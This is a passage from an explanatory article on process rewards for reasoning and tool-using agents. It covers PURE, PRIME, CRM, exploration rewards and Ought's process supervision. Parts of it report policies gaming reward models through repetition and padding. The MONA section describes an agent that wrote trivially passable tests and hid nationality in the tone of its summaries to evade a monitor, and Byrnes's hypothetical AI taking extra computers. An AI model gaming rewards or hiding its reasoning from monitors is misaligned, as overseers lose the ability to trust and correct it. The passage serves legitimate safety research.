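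The answer check also has weaknesses. In a run with doubled step rewards, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the check at update 361, and accuracy had collapsed by update 365. Relabelling those responses as wrong helped little, because the policy shifted to kinds of repetition that the detector missed. The PRM might have caught this repetition if its training data had included examples of it.

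### A repaired mistake under the minimum

The minimum penalises repaired solutions in training, as it does in ranking. In the table of example solutions, the repaired solution and the one that ends in a mistake both have a minimum of 0.2. Training on the minimum alone therefore does not reward the policy for repairing a mistake. Under PURE's definition, steps after the lowest-scoring one have a return of zero, so the step scores give the repair no credit.

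Steps before the mistake also get its low return. Cheng and colleagues reason that these steps led the model to make it. But if the programmer agent runs a useful diagnostic test and then edits the wrong line, the test gets the same return as the edit, so up to the worst step, the minimum assigns credit almost as crudely as GRPO does.

Adding a reward for right answers restores the incentive to repair mistakes, since the repaired solution then earns 1.2 and the failed one 0.2. But the repaired solution still earns much less than the 1.8 for a solution that never went wrong, and a policy trained on these rewards may learn to avoid risky approaches as well as careless mistakes. The reward for right answers also has no effect on problems without an answer key, which made up nine-tenths of the problems in PURE's combined runs.

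Summing the step scores would reward the repair, but also any padding around it. Summing changes in a forecast of success, as in potential-based shaping, would avoid rewarding the padding. But a correctness score isn't a forecast, so changes in it don't measure changes in the chance of success. Two other methods address the padding problem by tying the step rewards to the final result.

### Step rewards tied to the final result

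PRIME, which Cui and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, needs no step labels. Its reward model is itself a language model, and the reward for each token $y_t$ compares that model's probability for the token with a fixed reference model's:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training adjusts the reward model $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these rewards predicts whether the answer is right. Each step reward is therefore one part of that prediction.

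PRIME also keeps training the reward model while the policy learns. If the policy starts to pad its wrong solutions, the next batch of outcome labels marks them as wrong, and the reward model can learn to score the padding lower. A fixed PRM cannot be corrected this way. But PRIME needs an answer key throughout training, and its outcome labels do not show which step deserves the credit, because many ways of dividing the total score among the steps predict the same result.

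Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define step rewards that have a fixed relation to the final result. (They are not the Qwen team that compared sources of step labels.) Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling or CRM, treats a solution as a series of chances to go wrong. A solution enters a "wrong state" when it can no longer lead to the right answer. Let $h(t)$ be the probability that this happens at step $t$, given that it hasn't happened before. The probability of still being on course after step $t$ is

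$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big)$$

and the reward for step $t$ is the change in its logarithm:

$$r_t = \log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

If three steps have probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.5 of ruining the solution, their rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.69. The total, −0.76, is the logarithm of 0.47, the probability that none of the three steps ruins the solution. No step can receive a positive reward, and a harmless padding step, which has $h$ close to 0, receives a reward close to 0.

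CRM trains its reward model on the Math-Shepherd data. For correct solutions, training raises the final probability $S(T)$. For wrong ones, it lowers $S(T)$ and raises the probability that the solution went wrong at the labelled step. When trained without these error locations, a CRM choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem was right 38.2% of the time, worse than a majority vote. Training with a tenth of the locations raised this to 47.6%, and training with all of them raised it to 56.6%.

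Zhang, Shan and colleagues then compared several rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training reward | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| Li and Li's ranking PRM | 72.0% | 34.3% | 13.3% | 52.5% |
| PURE, step scores only | 76.0% | 36.7% | 26.6% | 70.0% |
| CRM, step scores only | 77.8% | 39.3% | 43.3% | 67.5% |
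| Right answers only | 76.2% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| PRIME | 81.2% | 40.8% | 26.6% | 72.5% |
| PURE with right answers | 82.4% | 41.3% | 23.3% | 70.0% |
| CRM with right answers | 80.4% | 42.1% | 33.3% | 72.5% |

CRM alone beat outcome-only training on all four of these benchmarks and on two others, although its lead on MATH-500 was only eight problems. On AIME 2024, it solved 13 of 30 questions, against 9 for outcome-only training. Rewarding right answers as well reduced CRM's score there to 10 but improved its results on the other five benchmarks. PRIME beat outcome-only training on three of the six, tied on one and lost on two. PURE, when also rewarded for right answers, solved 28 of the 40 AMC questions here, five fewer than in its developers' own test, so small differences on these benchmarks mean little.

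With the ordinary PRM and the ranking PRM, the reward rose quickly during training while accuracy fell. Responses grew much longer and more repetitive. The measure of repetition, which is the share of two-word or three-word sequences that duplicate an earlier one, whichever is higher, approached its maximum of 1. A six-word line written a hundred times would score about 0.99. In one example, the policy worked through a problem about an arithmetic sequence and then repeatedly wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms". Under CRM, training stayed stable and accuracy improved. Expressions such as "rethink" and "let's check" also became more frequent, but the count includes ordinary words such as "however", so it doesn't establish that the policy corrected more mistakes.

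The logarithm alone does not explain CRM's stability. When the researchers took logarithms of the other two PRMs' scores, responses became very short instead of very long, which is understandable because every step then lowers the total reward. But responses also became very short when they gave CRM's own reward model the reward $1-h(t)$, which is positive and should favour extra steps. All three variants scored 71.4% on MATH-500, about the same as the untrained model's 71.8% in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

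CRM's derivation starts from potential-based shaping, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential. However, the theorem that shaping preserves the best policies applies when the shaping rewards are added to a true reward. When CRM trains a policy without known correct answers, there is no true reward, and the leftover final potential, $\log S(T)$, is the whole objective. A policy could then gain by writing wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly. The runs showed no sign of this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

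The definition of a wrong state partly solves the problem of repaired mistakes. A mistake that the model can still correct leaves the right answer reachable, so an accurate $h$ would be low. But $S(t)$ can never rise, so if the reward model gives a repairable mistake an $h$ of 0.6, $S(t)$ stays at 0.4 or below even after a perfect repair, whereas a rollout forecast would go back up.

### Where step rewards did not help

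The report on DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), a reasoning model that learned mainly from outcome rewards, lists PRMs among its developers' unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues point out. The developers gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. The developers accepted that a PRM can help rank finished answers or guide a search, but found its benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the added computation and complexity.

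Liu and colleagues found that step rewards didn't help on a task where outcome rewards failed badly. They trained three small Qwen models on chains of facts about restaurant prices, such as one dish costing 18 dollars more than another. Each problem had 15 unknown prices and needed 5 to 14 steps. Half the problems lacked a necessary link, and the right answer to those was "Unknown". After GRPO, all three models answered "Unknown" every time, so they got only the unanswerable problems right. On a second set of problems, in propositional logic, the models scored 50%, 61% and 78% after GRPO, where guessing gives 50%.

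Liu and colleagues then tried many kinds of process reward. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, line or explicit marker. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, or blended the two rewards. The step scores came from a language model acting as judge, from rules that checked intermediate prices, or from measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these rewards gave a useful training signal for any of the three models on either set of problems. They add that even a reward that was plausible for one set would not suit the other.

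The paper describes these attempts only briefly and gives no scores, so it is unclear whether the step rewards were inaccurate, easy to exploit or badly combined with GRPO. The price-checking rules are the most informative case because they compared intermediate results with known values, so a learned judge's errors can't explain their failure.

The method that did work added one correct solution to every group of attempts, so that there was always a success to compare with the failures and the advantages didn't all fall to zero. On the price problems, the three models reached 61%, 66% and 99%. The added solutions worked through every branch of the network, including irrelevant ones, and followed the path to the answer last. Most of these steps contribute nothing when the problem has an answer, but the model needs them to justify "Unknown" when it doesn't.

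Scoring a model's private reasoning, the text it writes before its answer and doesn't show to users, carries a separate risk. The model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer shows what it is doing, and anyone monitoring the text would miss misbehaviour. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see this reasoning during reinforcement learning. A developer who adopts this rule gives up step rewards for that text.

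## Tool-using agents and actions that only gather information

Many steps taken by a tool-using agent, such as searching the web or listing the files in a folder, change what the agent knows but not the state of its task. Such a step is useful only if it improves a later choice. A line of mathematics becomes part of the solution and can be marked right or wrong, but a search query can't. The diagnostic test in the programmer agent's task was a step of this kind. Even under the net-progress reward in ViStep-RL, such a step receives no reward unless the designers have made it a subgoal.

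### Two clues that are useless alone

Rewarding the agent for what it learns, an obvious remedy, can also mislead it. Suppose a computer picks two bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent must say whether they differ (their exclusive-or). One tool reveals the first bit and another reveals the second. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.95 for each tool call the agent has made.

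| Calls made | Chance of a right answer if the agent stops | Expected reward if it stops | Information about the answer from the latest call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9025 | 1 bit |

The agent should make both calls, which nearly doubles its expected reward. But the first call reveals nothing about the answer, because if the first bit is 1, the second is still equally likely to match it or differ. A scorer that rewards information about the answer therefore gives the first call 0. If it also subtracts the penalty for the call, the call scores −0.025 and answering immediately scores 0, so a myopic learner will guess.

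The second call brings a gain of 0.4275. A learner that counts this later gain at more than about 6% of its full size will prefer the two calls, because the gain then outweighs the early loss.

The designer could instead reward the agent for obtaining any new fact. Both calls would then earn credit, but so would a call to a third tool that reveals an unrelated bit. Rewarding only the relevant facts requires knowing which ones the agent will need.

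Estimating the chance of success from rollouts works better, provided the policy sometimes makes another call after the first. Suppose that at each step the current policy calls an unused tool half the time and otherwise answers. Without discounting, its chance of success is 0.625 from the start and 0.75 after one call, so the first call receives a reward of +0.125. If the policy always answered after one call, its chance of success would stay at 0.5 and the call would receive no reward.

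### When process rewards preserve the best choices

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when a process reward is safe to maximise. Let a history $h$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the set of next actions that give the highest expected outcome if the agent continues as well as it can. Let $\mathcal{A}_S(h)$ be the corresponding set for the total process reward. Every policy that is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

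$$\mathcal{A}_S(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{at every history } h$$

Suppose that, at every history, each action that is best for the process reward is also best for the outcome. Then a policy that chooses only actions that are best for the process reward also chooses only actions that are best for the outcome. If this condition fails at some history, a process-optimal policy may take an action there that is not best for the outcome. The condition fails even if a good action and a bad one tie as best for the process reward, because the policy may choose either.

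The condition is close to a definition, but it shows which quantities to compare. Individual scores may look wrong as long as the totals rank the actions correctly. In the exclusive-or task, a score of −0.025 for the first call does no harm if the learner adds the second call's score to it.

The process totals can also differ from the expected outcomes. Wu and colleagues prove that the best choices stay the same if every total is off by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. At the start of the exclusive-or task, that gap is 0.9025 − 0.5 = 0.4025, so errors of up to 0.2 don't change the best choice there. Potential-based shaping meets the condition exactly.

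A scorer that looks only at the latest tool result can't meet the condition in this task. Suppose the agent has made both calls and the second returned 1. The bits match if the first call returned 1 and differ if it returned 0. The scorer can't distinguish these two histories, so it gives each possible answer the same score in both. In at least one of them, the wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one.

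### A task whose best policy can be computed

Wu and colleagues built a task called Bayesian Tool Selection to find out what models learn from each kind of reward. The agent must identify the target from four possibilities. It has six tools, and each call returns one of three results, with probabilities that depend on the target. The prompt lists these probabilities, the cost of each tool and the agent's budget. A right answer earns a reward of 1, discounted for the total cost of the calls.

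The four targets form two groups of two. One tool gives noisy evidence about the group, and two specialist tools each separate the targets within one group. The group test is therefore useful largely because it helps the agent choose which specialist to call next. Two more tools are weaker shortcuts, and the last returns only noise. The probabilities, costs and labels change from task to task, so the agent can't memorise a fixed sequence of calls.

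A program can compute the best policy by updating the probabilities of the targets after each result and working backwards from the last possible call. Over 256 tasks, this policy earned 0.770 on average. A one-step planner, which chooses each call as if it had to answer immediately afterwards, earned 0.716. The best fixed sequence of calls, chosen before seeing any results, earned 0.683.

They then trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on several different rewards, with five runs for each. The one-step process reward scored each call by how much it raised the agent's confidence and certainty, after allowing for cost, and gave no credit for later scores. Another version combined the outcome reward with a potential-based reward whose potential the researchers had slightly and deliberately distorted. They tested the trained models on 1,024 situations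 in which the best policy and the one-step planner clearly prefer different actions.

| Training | Agreed with the best policy | Agreed with the one-step planner |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| One-step process reward | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Outcome reward with potential-based shaping | 87.9% | 8.8% |
| Direct imitation of the best policy | 93.4% | 4.3% |

The models trained on one-step rewards had learned to interpret the evidence. A linear read-out of their internal activations recovered the probabilities of the four targets almost as accurately as it did for the outcome-trained models. But when the researchers raised the number of remaining calls from two to four without changing the evidence, the outcome-trained models moved 19% of their probability to other actions, close to the reference policy's 20%, while the models trained on one-step rewards moved 2%, because future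 calls had never affected their reward.

Adjusting the one-step score didn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tried 12 versions, which differed in how they weighted confidence against certainty and in how strongly each result counted. Each version violated the ordering condition in 38% to 52% of a broader set of 4,096 situations.

### Giving each call credit for later gains

Giving each call some credit for the gains that followed did help. Here the researchers used a version of the score that measures only the change in confidence, discounted for cost. They varied a credit discount from 0, where a call gets only its own score, to 1, where later scores count in full. At 0, the optimal actions are the same as the one-step planner's. At 1, the scores add up to the discounted final confidence minus the initial confidence. The final confidence equals, on average, the chance of being right,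 so the optimal actions are the same as for the outcome reward.

| Credit discount | Situations that broke the condition, of 1,024 | Models' agreement with the best policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 6.9% | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 836 | 21.0% | 0.725 |
| 0.7 | 482 | 49.0% | 0.737 |
| 0.9 | 58 | 84.3% | 0.748 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 87.8% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0 | 87.9% | 0.750 |

The models' choices changed with the condition. The models also needed far more patience than the 6% that suffices in the exclusive-or task, probably because a short-sighted agent here can usually choose a tool that helps a little at once, so a call whose benefit comes later has to outweigh that immediate gain. On the broader set of situations, a few violations remained even at 0.98, although the differences in value were then tiny.

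Myopia looks less harmful in the returns than in the agreement figures. Agreement was measured in 1,024 situations where the two policies differ, whereas returns were measured on ordinary tasks. On those tasks, the fully myopic models' returns were about 5% lower. The corrected process rewards also didn't clearly improve on the outcome reward alone. Training tasks allowed at most four calls, so it was fairly easy to assign credit from the outcome. The experiment shows how a process reward can do harm and how to prevent it, but it can't show how much a good one would help in a task with a hundred turns.

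Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary sentences and replied with one action. They measured how much probability would have to move to make the model's choices match a reference policy's. After outcome training, the model was 0.131 from the best policy and 0.191 from the one-step planner. After training on the one-step reward, it was 0.268 from the best policy and 0.114 from the planner.

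The models stayed closer to the same policy when the researchers reworded the descriptions. When the researchers attached descriptions to the wrong tools, the models' returns fell sharply, so the models had been relying on the descriptions' meaning. The contrast between rewards was weaker than in the small Transformers, where the corresponding distances after outcome training were 0.043 and 0.182. The prompts also gave the exact probability of every tool result, which an agent on the web never has. Because the process scores came from formulas, the results don't show how a learned PRM's errors would affect an agent's choices.

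### Rewarding exploration only when it helps

Outside such a task, nobody can compute the best policy, and telling an agent to gather more information can make it perform worse. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) instructed agents to try alternative actions in unfamiliar situations on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone. They tested four training methods, each with three model sizes, and the instruction lowered the success rate in eight of the twelve cases.

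Their own method, EAPO, trains the agent to decide when to explore. At every step the agent writes down what it wants to find out and what it has learned so far. A second model, $q$, estimates how likely such notes are in attempts that succeed from the current state. The reward for exploration is

$$\max\big\{\,q(\text{notes}),\ \gamma^2\, q(\text{notes and the new observation})\,\big\}$$

The discount is squared because exploration takes at least one step to make an observation and another to use it. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.4 for the current notes. A new page that raises $q$ to 0.8 lifts the reward to 0.81 × 0.8, or about 0.65. If $q$ were already 0.7, the agent would have no reason to look for the same page, since 0.65 is less than 0.7. In the exclusive-or task, notes that contain one bit should be more common in successful attempts than empty notes, so the first call could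 earn credit even though it leaves the answer as uncertain as before.

Two further changes help the agent learn from this reward. Before reinforcement learning, Hua and colleagues teach it to return to the previous screen, so that a bad exploratory click doesn't ruin the attempt. During training, they compare each action only with others taken in the same state after the same number of earlier visits. Otherwise an exploratory click would be compared with the well-informed action it made possible, and would look worse. When they removed this grouping, exploration rose at first and then collapsed, and performance fell with it.

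An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 82.1% of the AndroidWorld tasks, against 61.8% for the best of the other training methods. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, the figures were 64.3% and 55.6%. These gains come from the whole method, including the notes and the training in going back, and not from the exploration reward alone. In a direct test of that reward, the learned estimate worked about as well as one from many sampled continuations and avoided the computation they require. The agents took up to ten more steps per task on average. The paper puts the extra training time at about 30% in one place and under 15% in another.

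### Measuring the distance to the answer

A developer who already knows the answer to a question can use it to help score a search. In *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) build a graph for each training question that links the people, places and things involved, including the answer. Their example asks where the director of the film *Inception* was born. Christopher Nolan is one link from the answer, London, and science fiction is three links from it if the graph connects science fiction only to the film.

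Finding an entity that is $d$ links from the answer earns a reward of $2^{-d}$, so finding Nolan earns 1/2 and finding science fiction earns 1/8. The agent receives this reward once when a search first returns the entity and once more when the agent first mentions it in its reasoning, but not for repeats. In a graph for the exclusive-or task, each bit would be one link from the answer, so the first call would earn as much as the second.

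The method, called SAPO, adds these scores to GRPO cautiously. If $\hat A$ is the usual advantage of the whole attempt and $g_t$ is the step's score relative to the others in that attempt, limited to between −1 and 1, the step gets

$$A_t = \hat A + 0.5\,|\hat A|\,g_t$$

Steps therefore get between +0.5 and +1.5 in an attempt with advantage +1, and between −1.5 and −0.5 in one with advantage −1. The graph can never give a step in a failed attempt a positive advantage, which limits reward hacking. But a useful search in a failed attempt still gets a penalty, though a smaller one. Like GRPO, SAPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails equally.

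The researchers trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on four sets of difficult search questions.

| Model and training | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | xbench-DS | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, GRPO | 19.7% | 4.3% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, SAPO | 22.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% | 52.4% |
| 30 billion parameters, GRPO | 33.2% | 14.9% | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| 30 billion parameters, SAPO | 45.7% | 42.8% | 75.0% | 70.9% |

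The smaller model's gains are slight. On GAIA, the difference is one question out of 103. The larger model's jump on BrowseComp, from 14.9% to 42.8%, differs so much from the other results that it needs replication. The scores add only about 1% to the time for each training step. ARPO, which estimates the value of steps by branching off extra attempts, took 24% longer than GRPO and did worse with the smaller model.

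The method's success depends on the quality of the graph. When the answer nodes were corrupted at a 30% noise level, the smaller model fell below its GRPO results on both benchmarks tested. Attempts that ended in a right answer tended to get closer to the answer node, but the correlation between a step's score and final success was only 0.33. The method also needs a question with a definite answer. Because it measures closeness to the right answer, a search that rules out a plausible wrong one may earn little, even if the agent could not have been confident without it.

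### Checklists with prerequisites

Many requests to an assistant have no single right answer. For these, *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to convert a recorded conversation into a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each turn. In one example, a van costs more than the user's target of 500 dollars, and one checklist item is whether the assistant suggests cheaper options. Items can have prerequisites, and the assistant earns credit for an item only after satisfying them.

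The simplest rule gives this credit only to the step that satisfies the item, which leaves out the searches that led up to it. CM2 therefore includes a version that also credits every earlier step taken since the prerequisites were met. Suppose the programmer agent's checklist has two items, to reproduce the failure and then to name the faulty line. The agent runs a test that reproduces the failure, opens the wrong file, opens the right file and names the line. The last three steps all get credit for the second item. This rewards opening the right file, which satisfied no item by itself, but it rewards opening the wrong file just as much, because credit between one item and the next is as uniform as in GRPO.

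The researchers found that spreading rewards over more steps can make training unstable, because it amplifies errors by the judge and by the language model that simulates the tools. They recommend using detailed checklists but rewarding the agent at few points. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with CM2 scored 8, 10 and 12 points higher on three tool-use benchmarks than the same model after supervised training alone. This comparison shows that checklists can substitute for a missing answer key, but it doesn't show that crediting the preparatory steps caused the improvement.

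### Penalties for empty actions

A more cautious approach is to never give a single tool call a positive score. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train agents to repair software and carry out other tasks on a command line. Each attempt gets an outcome reward of 1 or −1. Each stage of the attempt, such as finding the cause of a fault, also gets 1 or −1, depending on whether the agent met the stage's goal. A single tool call gets −1 if it fits a pattern such as repeating the same command or running one that does nothing, and 0 otherwise.

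The penalties protect the stage rewards, some of which depend on a language model's judgement. If a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, an agent might run the same test several times just to get a favourable judgement. The penalty for empty repetition discourages this. The first run of a diagnostic test is neither a repetition nor an empty command, so it should incur no penalty, and it can share in the reward if its stage succeeds.

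| Result of the attempt | Step in a successful stage | Step in a failed stage | Step with a penalised call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

The method uses these combined rewards only if all the attempts at a problem fail or at least 75% succeed. Otherwise, the outcomes differ enough to learn from, so it uses only the outcomes. Unlike SAPO, it can learn from a problem that the agent never solves, because some attempts get through more stages than others.

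The agent also begins every attempt by exploring the files and writing a plan. Much of the information gathering happens in this planning phase, for which Wang and colleagues use only the outcome reward. Their 27-billion-parameter model solved 77.3% of the tasks in TerminalBench-2.1, and across three benchmarks their models scored an average of 9.89 percentage points higher than the models they started from. These figures are for the complete system, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalties.

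### Scoring a step after the attempt is over

Another way to judge a search is by how the agent later used it. SeekJudge (July 2026) reads the whole attempt and marks a step wrong only if it harmed the result or if a later step used its error. A search that found nothing is acceptable, and so is a misread file that the agent never relied on. The judge can also assess the first call in the exclusive-or task, because it can see the second call and the right answer.

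Judging steps in hindsight removes much of the guesswork. Developers can use those judgments as training labels or to find out why an attempt failed. But choosing among unfinished attempts, or stopping an agent before it does damage, requires a score while the attempt is still under way. Developers can train a scorer for this on labels from hindsight, much as they use rollouts to train a PRM to forecast.

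Judging each step as it happens can require reading far more tokens than judging the whole attempt at the end. For an average 64-turn attempt in the software-repair set-up from Zhang's survey, a judge that waits until the end reads about 131,000 tokens. A language model that rereads everything so far after each turn would read about 4.3 million, if the turns are equally long and it can't reuse its earlier work. A process reward model that scores all the turns in a single pass avoids this rereading. Judging steps in hindsight also takes fewer resources than rollouts, which may need a fresh copy of the environment for every continuation.

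A more serious objection is that a harmless result may be due more to luck than to good judgement. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without first looking inside, and the folder holds only temporary files. The deletion did no harm, so SeekJudge's rule, applied literally, gives no reason to mark it wrong. In another attempt, the agent lists the files first, finds the same temporary files and deletes them. The listing didn't change the result, so it looks like a wasted step.

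If one such folder in 200 contains something important, a group of eight attempts that skip the check has only a 4% chance of including a loss. In the other 96% of groups, checking only lowers the reward. Over enough attempts, the agent will still learn to check, but only if the reward reflects how bad the rare losses are, which a label of "right" or "wrong" can't do. Suppose the check lowers the reward by 0.01 and a loss turns a success worth 1 into a failure worth 0. Preventing losses then adds 0.005 to the average reward, which is less than the penalty for checking, so the agent does best to skip the check. If the reward for a loss were −10 instead of 0, preventing losses would add 0.055, and the agent would do best to check.

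A scorer can excuse a fruitless search because it did no harm, but it shouldn't excuse a reckless deletion for the same reason. To judge the deletion, the scorer has to consider what the agent knew when it acted and estimate what else might have been in the folder, even when the result is already known. People who rate an agent's actions after seeing the consequences face the same difficulty. A developer can use hindsight to decide whether a search was useful and still require a check before any action that the agent can't undo.

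## Rewarding each step by an overseer's forecast of its consequences

Some safety researchers want to train AI systems entirely on judgements that an overseer makes before anyone knows the consequences, such as that deleting an unchecked folder is reckless. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this in "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", an essay for the research organisation Ought. Its main part, *The spectrum* (2022), describes an AI adviser on hiring, trading and product launches. If developers supervised outcomes, they would train the adviser on business returns, and it would learn to recommend decisions that look good in hindsight. Supervising the process would instead mean training it on decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools, judges to be good in advance.

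One practical reason to prefer the supervisor's judgement is that scoring a thirty-year forecast by its outcome would take thirty years. Another reason is safety, because a plan can succeed in a way its owner would reject. If a product launch makes money by misleading customers in its advertising, training on returns rewards it as much as an equally profitable honest one. Ought expects this problem to grow as AI systems become more capable, because a capable system may find it easier to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution than to do its task well.

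Step scores don't remove the danger if the learner also counts later rewards, because a step that looks harmless can set up a deception that earns reward later. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, attributes the protection to how training assigns credit. He analyses Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, in which an AI thinks in a closed environment and then proposes its next step. Auditors pick some proposals at random and rate them without carrying them out. The AI learns from these ratings, and nothing that happens after a proposal affects the credit for it.

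If an AI takes over a few extra computers without permission and finishes its project sooner, outcome training would make it more likely to do this again, and on a larger scale. Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's scheme would prevent this gradual reinforcement. The AI could still learn to mislead the auditors with persuasive explanations, which he considers much less dangerous. It could also acquire long-term goals of its own. An AI that cares about the future will often propose steps that auditors like, so the audits could strengthen those goals until the AI reaches a situation where they conflict with the auditors' wishes. Byrnes considers this a massive unsolved problem, and the audits do little to address it.

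### Moving foresight from the learner to the overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it at Google DeepMind. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step hacking, the high return depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. MONA is meant to prevent only multi-step hacking.

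At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a$ that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA replaces the expected later rewards with a number that an overseer supplies:

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model. The learner is myopic, but it can still learn to prepare for the future if the approval rewards preparation, just as the myopic learner at the wall could with a good enough potential.

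The programmer agent learns to run its diagnostic test if the overseer correctly sets the approval for running it at 0.9, since editing immediately is worth only 0.4. If the overseer doesn't realise that the agent can interpret the test's output, and so forecasts a 0.3 chance of success, the agent learns to skip the test. It would learn this even if every attempt that began with the test had succeeded, because MONA never passes the reward for a working fix back to the test.

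The agent can't accumulate reward by repeating the test, because MONA doesn't add up the approvals from different steps. A repeated test would tie with the edit at 0.9, and a small penalty for each run would break the tie.

Farquhar and colleagues also work out what each kind of learner has an incentive to control. A learner has an incentive to control something if changing it could raise the quantity that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this includes every later state and reward, while in MONA it includes only the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent therefore has no reason to prepare a deception that would earn a reward later, but it has a reason to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

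They prove two results about MONA's performance, both assuming perfect optimisation. If the approval equals the expected later rewards under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals those under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. The agent can improve on the expert because at every step it picks the action from which the expert would go on to earn the most, and the expert might not have thought of that action.

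Both theorems concern the measured reward, which the method's users distrust. If a hack earns the highest measured reward, the best policy by that measure is the hack, and approval calculated from that policy would favor it. MONA is therefore only as safe as the overseer's idea of a good continuation. The researchers also acknowledge that an agent could still stumble on a multi-step hack if the preparatory step earned approval for some other reason.

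### Three experiments with the same rewards and different credit

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which a multi-step hack would increase the reward. In the two that used a language model, both methods received the same rewards for each step. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the choice of the first.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for whether its input was valid and its expected output correct, but not for whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the fraction of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. One problem in the dataset asks whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. Ten correct tests could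 all use such triangles, and a program that always returned "True" would pass them all.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests of this kind, often all with the same correct output. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program, so an ordinary learner had a strong reason to choose tests that would be easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on held-out tests that the agent hadn't written. MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-out tests.

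MONA removed the reward for making tests easy, but it didn't teach the agent to write varied tests, since the approval didn't depend on variety. The agent therefore kept its existing habits, which were partly artificial. Gemini was already too good at these problems to improve, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

The loan experiment used invented applications. The agent first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its summary. The researchers had labelled every Welsh applicant "accept" and every English applicant "reject". Decisions based on whether income exceeded expenses would match these labels 70% of the time, and decisions based on nationality would always match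 them.

The ordinary learner scored higher than any agent could without using nationality, while the monitor detected almost nothing to penalise. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. The summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 mentioned a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary described the margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration. Such changes greatly reduced the ordinary learner's score but had no effect on MONA's, which stayed close to the best possible without nationality.

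Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models can already learn to hide their reasoning from a monitor, and they advise against including a monitor's score in the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. But in one run they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still encoded nationality in its tone without naming it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding the final decision can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the agent to hide it.

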